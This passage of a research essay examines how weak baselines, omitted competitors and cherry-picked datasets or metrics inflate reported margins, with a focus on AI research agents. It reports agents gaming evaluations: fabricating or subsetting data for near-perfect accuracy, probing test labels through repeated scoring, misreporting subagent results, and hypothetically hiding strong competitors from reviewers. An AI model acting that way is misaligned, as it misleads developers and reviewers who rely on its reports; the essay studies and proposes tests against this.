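Kharazmi and colleagues tested whether a method that improves weak search results also improves strong ones. They applied nine versions of "diversification", which reorders results to cover several meanings of a query, to 71 sets of results that teams had submitted to TREC. They then grouped the sets by their original quality. One version, xQuAD, used an official list of each query's possible meanings. It significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak sets, 25 of the 42 medium ones and one of the ten strong ones. A version without such a list improved eight of the weak sets and none of the strong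 ones, and made two of the strong ones significantly worse.

The strong sets still had room to improve. An ideal reordering scored 24% higher on average than the diversified results, for weak and strong sets alike. Testing on many weak baselines showed, at best, that a technique was unlikely to harm a strong system.

Ten strong sets are a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in a separate experiment on searching short social media posts. A method's margin over a weak competitor may therefore be almost no evidence of what the method adds to the best one. Yet none of the baselines in seven diversification papers from 2010 to 2012 fell in the strong group.

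### A rule for judging incomplete comparisons

In a typical debate in research on teams of language models, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Researchers often compare the team with a single copy that answers once. A better comparison is a vote among the team's first answers, which is often a strong competitor and needs no extra computation.

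Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies of such teams. In one of them, by Choi, Zhu and Li, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, the debating team's answer 71.5% and the vote's 74.7%. Debate appears to add 4.5 points when it is compared only with a single answer, but compared with the vote, it makes the answers about 3 points worse.

PACE judges such comparisons by resources such as the amount of text generated, the cost or the number of answers. The researcher declares which resources to match before looking at the results. A team of models then gets one of three verdicts:

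- No gain from teamwork, if a competitor without communication uses no more of the declared resources and scores at least as well.
- A gain, if the team beats a competitor that uses at least as much of them. The gain holds only against that competitor.
- Undetermined, if the team has beaten only competitors with fewer resources.

The rule treats wins and losses differently because a team's extra resources could explain its win over a competitor that had fewer, but if the team loses, those resources clearly didn't help enough.

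Of 516 team set-ups, 356 showed no gain, 51 showed a gain and 109 were undetermined. Some of the 356 lost even to a single answer, so including a missing competitor would not have changed their result. A more direct test uses the 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote or similar competitor. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared against the stronger competitor. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer had been clearly larger than chance variation.

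These figures don't show how common the problem is across the field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment on difficult exam questions, in which debate scored 56.7% and a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% while using less text. That difference was within the margin of error, and the experiment used a small, fairly old model.

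A developer could use the rule to reward a research agent only for beating a competitor that had at least as large a compute budget. This would stop the agent from winning through extra compute, but the agent could still choose a weak competitor and give it a large budget.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies have a similar incentive when they pay for a trial of their own drug against a rival's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. Two physicians read 30 abstracts with the drug names and doses hidden, and in 27 of them they judged that the sponsor's drug came out ahead. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

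These trials are only partly comparable to leaving out a competitor, because they always included the rival drug. Many of the suspected biases look more like under-tuning. For example, research from the mid-1990s suggested that the best dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, but some later trials by competing companies allowed up to 12 mg. Heres and colleagues also questioned which patients the trials admitted and how the reports presented their results, although they had no proof that any of this changed the outcomes.

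The trial data may have been sounder than the abstracts. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 patients, using outcomes the researchers had fixed in advance. Sponsorship significantly affected the results for only one pair of drugs.

But pooling can't supply a trial that nobody ran, and a missing trial is a closer parallel to leaving out a competitor. The nine drugs in the meta-analysis make 36 possible pairs. Olanzapine appeared in 48 trials and risperidone in 44, while many pairs had few trials or none. Amisulpride did about as well as olanzapine, but the trials compared it with only three of the other eight drugs. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that the results of statin trials tended to favour the sponsor's drug, and suggests that companies may fund the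 trials they expect to win. A research agent could likewise pick a competitor it expects to beat, with almost no effort, by reading published scores first.

### From oversight to strategy

Leaving out the strongest competitor is a causal Goodhart effect, because it raises the margin without changing the method. As with under-tuning, training can reinforce this even if the agent doesn't intend it.

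Leaving out the strongest competitor becomes adversarial when the agent chooses what to omit based on what the reviewer knows. Suppose a reviewer knows the three most popular email classifiers but hasn't heard of a better one that came out last month. The agent could run all three, tune them carefully and leave out the new one. A reviewer who checked only for familiar names and sensible tuning budgets would find nothing wrong. Giving the reviewer a longer list of methods would help until another strong one came out.

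### When the strongest competitor can't be run

Sometimes a researcher cannot run the strongest competitor. Kharazmi and colleagues report a growing concern that companies keep the best search methods, or the data behind them, to themselves. Public methods can also be hard to run. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues failed to reproduce 11 of the 18 neural recommenders they examined, and they note that tuning one can take days or weeks even on a small dataset.

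A competitor may also be poorly suited to the research question. Kharazmi and colleagues cite a tutorial that advises researchers to pick a strong baseline that shares the new method's principles and framework. If a new training technique raises a small email classifier's accuracy by 3 points, the right comparison is the same classifier trained without the technique, even if a large language model beats both. The researcher can then fairly claim that the technique helps small classifiers, but not that it advances the state of the art.

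These defences are reasonable but don't fit many of the cases above. Terrier was free, a popularity list needs no training, LU decomposition is in textbooks, and the vote reused answers the team already had. McGreivy and Hakim suggest ignorance as a more innocent explanation in their own field. Machine learning researchers often lack expertise in numerical methods, specialists in those methods publish few benchmarks, and even the specialists struggle to predict which solver will be fastest. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for an agent, which can search far more of the literature than a person can, but an agent may still fail to get a competitor's code to work.

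Knowing when the agent decided to leave out a competitor can help a developer judge whether the omission was honest. The developer could require the agent to list the known competitors before it sees any results, with a reason for each one it plans to leave out, and then check the logs to see whether it kept to the plan. If the agent ran a competitor, saw it win and dropped it from the report, it could not credibly claim later that the competitor took too many resources to run.

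An agent's reasons for leaving out a competitor should also be consistent. If it rejects one because it needs 40 hours of computing time, it shouldn't spend 60 hours tuning its own method. When it can't run a competitor, it can quote the published score and explain why the two results may not be comparable. McGreivy and Hakim similarly recommend that authors justify their baseline in a separate passage, consult specialists and admit when they don't know which method is best.

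A pattern across many projects is stronger evidence that an agent avoids strong competitors than a single omission is. If an agent runs five of ten competitors and chooses them without regard to strength, it will miss the strongest in about 50 of 100 projects. Missing it in 65 would be three standard deviations above that. However, the strongest methods are often the newest and the most expensive to run, so an honest agent might also miss them more than half the time. A fair test would compare how often the agent leaves out strong competitors with how often it leaves out weak ones of similar age and cost.

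### Measuring the effect on agents

The studies of search engines, recommenders and fluid solvers cover papers by people, and the PACE figures come from published comparisons in a single field. None of them measures how much margin agents gain by leaving out strong competitors when they are rewarded for that margin. An independent team could measure this while retuning a sample of agents' baselines, as in the test proposed for under-tuning. For each comparison, specialists would list the competitors that existed when the project began. The team would then tune and run as many of them as its budget allowed, and record how far the best one scored above the agent's retuned baseline.

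The result would be a minimum, because the specialists' list might omit an even stronger competitor. The team should report competitors that the agent could easily have run separately from those it could not have obtained. If most of the added margin came from omitting unavailable methods, changing the reward would do little to reduce it.

The training experiment proposed for under-tuning compares a reward based on the agent's own baseline with one based on a fixed baseline. It could also show whether the reward causes omissions. Developers would give every agent working code for ten competitors but a budget to run only five, so that neither cost nor lack of access could explain why an agent left out a particular competitor. Under each reward, half the agents would see a table of the competitors' published scores. If agents rewarded against their own baseline learned to leave out the strongest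 competitor, and did so mainly when they had seen the table, they would be using the published scores to avoid it.

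## How much margin comes from choosing datasets and metrics

An agent that tunes its baseline well and runs the strongest competitor can still choose which datasets and metrics to use for the comparison. Stoltz and colleagues list this as a separate pitfall, since whoever evaluates a language model can also pick which benchmarks to report. In the email classifier example, the choice of datasets added 1.5 points to the margin. This takes little effort, because the agent often has all the results already and only has to leave some out.

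### Picking three datasets out of ten

Suppose a new email classifier is slightly worse than the baseline, and its margin across datasets is normally distributed with a mean of −0.5 points and a standard deviation of 2. An agent that tests it on ten datasets and reports the three with the largest margins will report about +1.6 points on average. The three largest of ten values lie, on average, 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. These average 1.07 standard deviations, or 2.1 points, and 2.1 − 0.5 is 1.6.

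The figure grows with the number of results the agent can choose from:

| What the agent reports | Average reported margin |
|---|---|
| Three datasets fixed in advance | −0.5 |
| Best three of 5 | 0.6 |
| Best three of 10 | 1.6 |
| Best three of 10, on the better of two metrics | 2.1 |
| Best three of 20 | 2.4 |
| Best three of 10, with the luckiest of three seeds on each | 2.6 |
| Best three of 50 | 3.3 |

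The row with two metrics exaggerates the effect because it assumes that the metrics are unrelated. Accuracy and balanced accuracy, for example, usually rise together. The row with three seeds assumes that half the variance in single-run margins comes from the seed. If the agent instead averaged the results from the same three seeds, its best three datasets would show a margin of only 1.2, because averaging removes some of the noise. That is less than half the margin in the row, for the same computing time.

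Extra datasets have diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 10 adds 1 point, while going from 20 to 50 adds 0.9. An agent can therefore get much of the benefit from a fairly small search.

### How much of the margin is luck

If someone reran the agent's three chosen datasets with new seeds, the margin would probably fall. To see by how much, let v be the real margin on a dataset, e the noise and r = v + e the margin the agent observes. If v and e are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected real margin is

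E[v | r] = r × Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

The fraction is the share of the variance in r that comes from real differences rather than luck. A large r suggests both a dataset that suits the method and a lucky run, and the formula attributes part of r to each in proportion to how much each varies. If half the variance is real, an observed margin of 4 points implies a real margin of about 2. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It corrects for the regressional Goodhart effect, in which choosing high measurements also means choosing lucky ones.

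If margins centre on a value other than zero, they shrink towards that value. The agent's three datasets averaged 1.6, which is 2.1 points above the overall mean of −0.5. If half the variance is real, a rerun on those datasets would give about 0.6. In that case, half of the 2.1-point excess was luck, and the other half is a real advantage on three datasets that don't represent the rest.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same problem in business decisions. An executive who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and their estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options it averages about 2, according to the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

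The curse weakens when the options really differ, because luck then decides fewer of the choices. In a correction to their own figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the expected disappointment as 0.54, up from 0.22, when the three options lie one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

Their remedy is to shrink every estimate before choosing, with noisier estimates shrunk more. This leaves the ranking unchanged if all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can reverse the order if they aren't. Suppose real margins average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. One attempt reports a margin of 3 points from a single run, with a standard error of 2 points, and another reports 2 points from many runs, with a standard error of 0.5. Shrinkage turns the 3 into 0.6 and the 2 into 1.6. Rewarding the shrunken margin would therefore give the agent a reason to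 run more seeds.

Companies that run many online experiments face a similar bias, because they use the same data to pick a change and to estimate its effect. Mudd and colleagues (2025) note that the bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. They also propose a form of shrinkage. For a research agent, this correction works only if the developer knows how noisy the results are and whether the agent left out any runs, since the margin alone doesn't show whether it came from a single seed or the best of three.

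### Real wins on unrepresentative data

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of datasets for classifying series of measurements, uses a deliberately silly method to show how choosing datasets can produce a real but useless win. The method discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets chosen after seeing the results, but testing it on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. The method has no random seed, so rerunning it on the same 20 datasets would give the same wins.

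Shrinkage can't fix this, because the margin on those datasets is correct. What's missing is the rest of the archive.

Choosing among ordinary datasets gives an unrepresentative sample of ordinary conditions. This becomes an extremal Goodhart effect when the search reaches data where one margin no longer predicts the others as it usually does, such as 200 emails from a single sender who mixes two languages. A large margin there could appear in every rerun and still be almost no evidence about other emails. The shrinkage formula would also be misleading, because its estimate of how much true margins vary would come from ordinary datasets.

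### How easily the winner changes

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, on subjects such as tourism and road traffic. For each method, they looked for the group of datasets on which it ranked highest. With three datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could reach the top three. With four, the figures were 46% and 77%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three.

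A neural network called Informer ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet it came first on a suitable choice of five. To find the best of the 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, an agent only has to run each method once on every dataset and compare the combinations afterwards. Choosing four or five datasets is realistic, since forecasting papers typically use three to six.

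Other fields leave less room to gain from choosing datasets. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the scores of 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, to rank the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. That is enough variation to make a narrow win meaningless, but 49 of the 55 models couldn't win on any set. The top three were less stable and differed across almost 60 of the 70 sets.

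The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues compared the overall ranking of 11 models on a benchmark for processing long sequences with their rankings on its five individual tasks. The overall winner came first on none of the five, and four other models shared those first places. An agent that had developed any of those four could have presented it as the best by reporting only a task it won.

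Metrics and methods of averaging add further choices. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They varied four choices:

- nine selections from the 18 available datasets, such as only those with many patients
- two metrics, one of which measures only whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk, while the other also measures whether its probabilities are accurate
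- four ways to fill in a score when a method fails to run
- four ways to combine the scores into a ranking, such as the mean or the median

This gives 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others came second in at least one. The remaining method ignores all information about the individual patient, yet it still reached third place. Ten of the methods came last, or tied for last, in some combination.

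A researcher would not need to try all 288 combinations of choices to improve a favoured method's rank. Nießl and colleagues simulated a researcher who adjusts one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps that method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and another three came within one place of it. Eleven methods needed at most two adjustments. The choice of metric and datasets mattered most, and the treatment of failed runs mattered least.

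These three studies measure rank rather than score, so they show how easily the winner changes but not how much the choice of datasets and metrics adds to the margin. A method can move from fifth to first by gaining a tenth of a point, and Nießl and colleagues say that many of the differences in their data were small. The studies also don't separate luck from real differences between datasets.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

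Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. In the three months before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested ten.

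To measure the benefit of submitting more than once, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulation of the effect is less useful, because they put the gain from ten versions at about 100 points in one place and the gain from 20 versions at about 50 in another.

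LMArena, which operates the website, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The scores of the identical copies also had overlapping confidence intervals. LMArena calculates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain fades to zero as new votes come in. It adds that any provider may test several versions, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

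LMArena is right about the identical copies, because a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a standard error of about 11 points. But with that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high, which is more than the gap that separated five places on the leaderboard. This fits LMArena's figure of 11 points reasonably well, since more votes mean less noise.

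New votes remove the effect of luck, but a version that happens to suit the site's visitors keeps its advantage. LMArena considers this advantage real progress, because private testing helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry more about models that do well on the Arena and little else. They raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

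Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought the Arena's first replies on social media skipped the main complaint, that companies could publish their best score and quietly drop the others. In a longer reply, the Arena partly addressed this by saying that if a company has tested more than ten versions at once, the site will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. An agent's reward has no such later check unless the developer reruns the experiment before granting it.

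### One result in different units

A metric can change the size of a margin even when every prediction stays the same. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% is a gain of one point, but it also removes half the errors. Compare it with a second result, from 60% to 65%:

| Unit | From 98% to 99% | From 60% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 12.5% |
| Increase relative to the old accuracy | 1.0% | 8.3% |

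Each unit is reasonable, but an agent allowed to choose between them after seeing the results can always pick the one that makes its result look larger.

An agent can also raise a ratio by shrinking its denominator. The headroom measure that Chen and colleagues used, for example, divides the margin by the distance from the baseline to the best possible score. The agent can make this ratio large by picking datasets where the baseline is already close to that score. On a test set of 200 emails, going from 98% to 99% means getting two more emails right, and the ratio is 50%. The agent could also argue that the best possible score is below 100%. If the baseline scores 90% and the new method 92%, the ratio is 20% when the best possible score is 100%. If the agent lowers that score to 95%, claiming that people agree on only 95% of the labels, the ratio becomes 40%.

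Averaging ratios makes this worse. Suppose a method gains 2 points on each of four datasets. The baseline is 40 points below the ceiling on three of them and 2.5 points below on the fourth. The ratios of gain to distance are 5%, 5%, 5% and 80%, which average 24%. Dividing the total gain by the total distance gives 6.5%. A similar problem occurs with Atari games, where researchers usually express scores relative to a human player's. Dehghani and colleagues note that a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean because programs outscore people there by orders of magnitude. Methods therefore rank differently by mean than by median.

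A developer who wants to reward a ratio should therefore fix the ceiling, the datasets and the method of averaging before the agent starts.

### What a paired bootstrap can correct

Statistical tests deal with some of this. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a strict one for small improvements. The researcher trains the baseline and the new method with the same seed, records the difference in their scores, and repeats this for several seeds. A bootstrap then resamples these differences with replacement to estimate a confidence interval for their average. A sign-flip test calculates how often an average at least as large would arise if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher may claim an improvement only if the interval lies above zero and the sign-flip probability is below 5%.

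Du tried this on two image datasets and one of news headlines, with three seeds each. In one headline experiment, the new method gained an average of 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. A common test that ignores the pairing gave a p-value of 0.003, which would count as highly significant in most papers. The sign-flip test gave 0.24, so the claim failed the strict rule. The claim failed that rule in all six experiments where the methods differed.

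With three seeds, the rule could not have detected a gain of any size. Three differences have only eight possible patterns of signs, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are always at least as extreme as the result, so the exact probability can't fall below 2/8, or 25%. Du suggests that five or more seeds would allow the rule to detect moderate gains, but the minimum with five is 2/32, or 6%, which is still too high to pass, so a researcher needs at least six.

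The bootstrap has the opposite weakness. If all three differences are positive, every sample drawn from them has a positive average, so the interval lies above zero. A method with no effect will produce three positive differences by chance one time in eight. Du's experiments can't show how often the full rule accepts a method with no effect, because the control compared two identical programs with identical seeds, so the difference was always exactly zero.

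With enough seeds, a paired bootstrap measures how much of a margin might be seed noise on a given dataset, but it cannot correct for results the agent left out. Suppose a useless method has a 2.5% chance of a significant win on any one dataset. Its chance of at least one such win is 22% over ten datasets, and would be 64% over 40 combinations of dataset and metric if the combinations were independent. A stricter threshold can compensate, but only if the person running the test knows how many combinations the agent tried.

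The test also doesn't help if the method really wins on the chosen datasets. More seeds would only narrow the interval around a margin that doesn't hold on other datasets. Resampling whole datasets would help if the agent reported all ten. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the average margin would then run from about −1.9 to 0.9 points, which is no evidence of an improvement. If the agent reported only the best three, resampling wouldn't help, because those results contain no information about the other seven.

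### Reasons to let the agent choose

Many methods are meant for particular data. A classifier designed for short, misspelled messages should be tested on them, and a poor score on legal contracts would not count against it. Metrics can also suit particular uses. In the survival study, a hospital that only needs to know which patients are most at risk could reasonably use the metric that doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate.

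Standard benchmarks are also biased towards certain methods. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging over a fixed set of tasks favours well-rounded methods over those that do one thing very well. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks they count involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits some model designs better than others. If a developer rewarded agents only for their margin on such a benchmark, the agents would get little reward for useful specialised methods.

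An agent can defend its choice of datasets by stating in advance which property of the data should matter, then testing the method on new datasets that have this property. For example, if the method works on short messages for the reason the agent gives, it should also beat the baseline on short messages the agent has never seen. The agent should also limit the claim in the paper to the kind of data it tested.

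Fixing the datasets and the metric before any results come in would remove the part of the excess that comes from luck. In the example with ten datasets, an agent that can't predict where its method does well would then report −0.5 on average instead of 1.6. But an agent that could predict the real differences perfectly would still choose the three most favourable datasets and report 1.0. A rerun would confirm that margin, because the method really is better on those three. Someone else would have to choose the datasets, or draw them at random once the method is finished, to remove this part too.

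Nießl and colleagues observe that readers can't check when researchers made their choices. An agent's logs would record this. They also suggest hiding the names of the methods until the analysis is complete. An agent knows which method is its own, so a separate program would have to run the comparison and return unlabelled scores while the agent chooses a metric. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend the simpler rule of publishing every score permanently. The equivalent for an agent would be to calculate the reward from all the datasets it ran.

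### Measuring the selection part

None of these studies measures how many points an agent gains by choosing the datasets and metric on which it compares its method. The independent team proposed for retuning agents' baselines could measure this by also rerunning the reported systems unchanged. It would first rerun them with new seeds on the agent's own datasets and metric, to see how much of the margin was luck. It would then run them with the field's usual metric on datasets drawn at random from all those available when the project began, to see how much came from unrepresentative data. In the example, the margin would fall from 1.6 to 0.6 after the first step and to −0.5 after the second.

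The logs would allow an easier check. If an agent ran ten datasets and chose three to report without regard to the results, those would be the best three in only one project out of 120 on average. Finding this in ten projects out of 100 would be strong evidence that agents chose datasets by their results, unless they had given a reason for their choice before they saw the scores.

To test whether the reward causes the selection, developers could adapt the training experiment proposed for under-tuning. Both copies of the agent would run the same 20 datasets and report any three. Developers would reward one copy for its margin on the three it reports, and the other for its margin on three drawn at random after the method is finished. If only the first copy's reported datasets became more favourable during training, the reward would be responsible, and the obvious fix would be to reward the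 margin on randomly drawn datasets. Existing selection experiments on AI scientist systems, such as those by Luo and colleagues, can't settle this because nobody had trained those systems on such a reward.

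## Whether AI research agents weaken their comparisons, and whether reviewers can tell

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often AI research agents under-tune their baselines or leave out the strongest competitor, or to have published an experiment in which developers trained an agent on its margin over a baseline that it set itself. Most evaluations can't supply this evidence, because the researchers fix the baseline to compare agents fairly. Each task in *FML-bench*, for example, starts from an existing method whose unmodified score is already recorded. Ding and colleagues catalogued the field's benchmarks and found that most reward finishing a task or answering accurately, while only a minority test whether the research is sound or reproducible.

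The existing evidence covers each half of the problem separately. In a few studies, agents chose their own comparisons but were not rewarded for beating them by a large margin. In most others, agents worked towards a high score while people controlled the comparison.

### Agents that chose their own comparisons

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closest to direct evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data reaching a model has changed since training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing. It designed its own experiments and comparisons and aimed to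 write a paper good enough for a leading conference, but no reward depended on its margin over a baseline.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no significant reward hacking, meaning hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick.

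The personas agent even ran a comparison that overturned its own paper's main claim. It trained a rival method for controlling a model's behaviour with the same training budget as its own method. An agent rewarded for its margin over the baseline would have had a reason to skip that run. The personas agent seems to have run this fair test only after an automated reviewer gave its draft 3 out of 10, when it also ran a series of stronger experiments. An agent that stopped at its first draft might therefore have kept the claim.

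This is encouraging, but the definition of reward hacking was narrow. One reviewer thought the results came from choices made after the fact and that the agent had hand-picked its five main personality traits. In its own final review, the agent described those traits as "the friendliest possible case". In the other project, according to the final review, the results rested on the agent's own reimplementations, which are weaker evidence than beating released code. Reimplemented competitors can easily be under-tuned, and only retuning them separately would show whether these were.

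Five runs on two questions are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an agent that isn't rewarded for its margin over the baseline will sometimes make a fair comparison that overturns its own result.

### Choosing datasets, metrics and results

In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested more specific kinds of misconduct in The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system. The researchers supplied the best existing score for each dataset, so neither system could weaken a baseline, but both could choose datasets and metrics. The researchers also invented the task, so that no model could remember it from training. In it, a program reads a row of coloured shapes and accepts or rejects it according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

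To test the choice of datasets, Luo and colleagues offered 20 of them, from very easy to very hard, under random names and in random order. Each system had to pick four. The best existing scores were higher on the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly took whatever came first: in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list. Removing the existing scores barely changed this. The AI Scientist-v2 chose fairly evenly without the scores but leaned towards easy datasets when it could see them:

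| Difficulty | Share of choices with existing scores | Share of choices without existing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system favoured datasets on which its own method did well. This is weak evidence of restraint, because both systems chose their datasets before running any method and so had no results to guide the choice. The researchers stopped Agent Laboratory once it had prepared its data, and asked The AI Scientist-v2 only for research plans.

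The preference for easy datasets wouldn't help an agent earn a margin reward either. An agent can beat an existing score of 95% by at most 5 points, but it can beat a score of 60% by up to 40. An agent trained on margins might therefore learn to prefer harder datasets.

The agents seemed to choose metrics arbitrarily rather than strategically. The task had two equally valid metrics, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers could make either metric look worse by mislabelling some of the test data. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the more flattering one. When the prompt listed the colour metric first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the more flattering one in the other three. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics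 in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it replaced them with measures it chose itself, and in the last two it reported only the less flattering metric.

Luo and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested whether the systems would cheat by using the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so an honest method could score no more than about 80% or 70%, and gave the systems these ceilings as the best existing scores. Neither system peeked at the test labels. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in four of those five it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory switched data in two of its 20 runs. The finished papers did not always mention these changes.

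A margin reward would have given those four runs 20 to 30 unearned points. The baseline's score was correct, but it came from different data, so the two scores were not comparable. A developer who keeps the baseline's score fixed therefore also has to check that the new method ran on the same test as the baseline.

Both systems showed a clear bias when choosing which experiment to take forward. Each uses a language model to judge several candidate experiments and pick the best. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates, ranked by their training and validation scores, and reversed the order of the test scores. The candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates:

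| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 went from never choosing the candidate with the worst validation score to choosing it about half the time. If the selecting model were given a margin over the agent's own baseline instead of a test score, it would probably favour attempts with weak baselines in the same way. Because this bias comes from the selection step, it could occur even if the model that runs the experiments never weakened a baseline on purpose.

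These systems are old. The AI Scientist-v2, for example, used o3-mini to write its code, and newer agents may make better choices. But any system that picks its best attempt by a visible score has the same weakness, however good its model is.

### Shortcuts that remain when people fix the comparison

Fixing the comparison removes two of the three routes to a false margin but leaves others open. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, provide the best example. (This is a different group from the one that retuned AdamW.) At Anthropic, they had agents work on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

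PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score, c is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels, and s is its score when trained with the method under test. PGR is the method's margin over the teacher, s − w, divided by the largest margin available, c − w. If the teacher scores 60%, correct labels give 80% and the method gives 75%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. People had tuned the earlier methods and measured both ends of the scale, so the agents could not have created this gap by neglecting a baseline. However, the agents did search for much longer, for a total of 800 hours.

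The agents still found ways to inflate their scores. They had no access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out a few test labels by changing single predictions and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

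Other shortcuts exploited patterns in the datasets. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it could label answers without the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns in advance but did not predict the ones the agents found. These shortcuts worked even on the harder problems set aside to check whether methods generalise, so the researchers ran the main contest on chat preferences, which were harder to exploit.

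Some of the improvement was real. The best method also worked on the maths and coding datasets, while a second worked on maths but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly. A margin over a fair baseline can therefore be a poor measure of how useful the method is elsewhere.

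*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. The researchers fixed the data and the scoring program, and the agent didn't set a baseline. Suppose the task is to predict how much customers spend, and the same customers appear in the training and test data. An agent can learn how spending depends on a customer's characteristics, or look up what each customer spent before. Looking it up gives a better score on the visible test but doesn't help on a hidden test with new customers.

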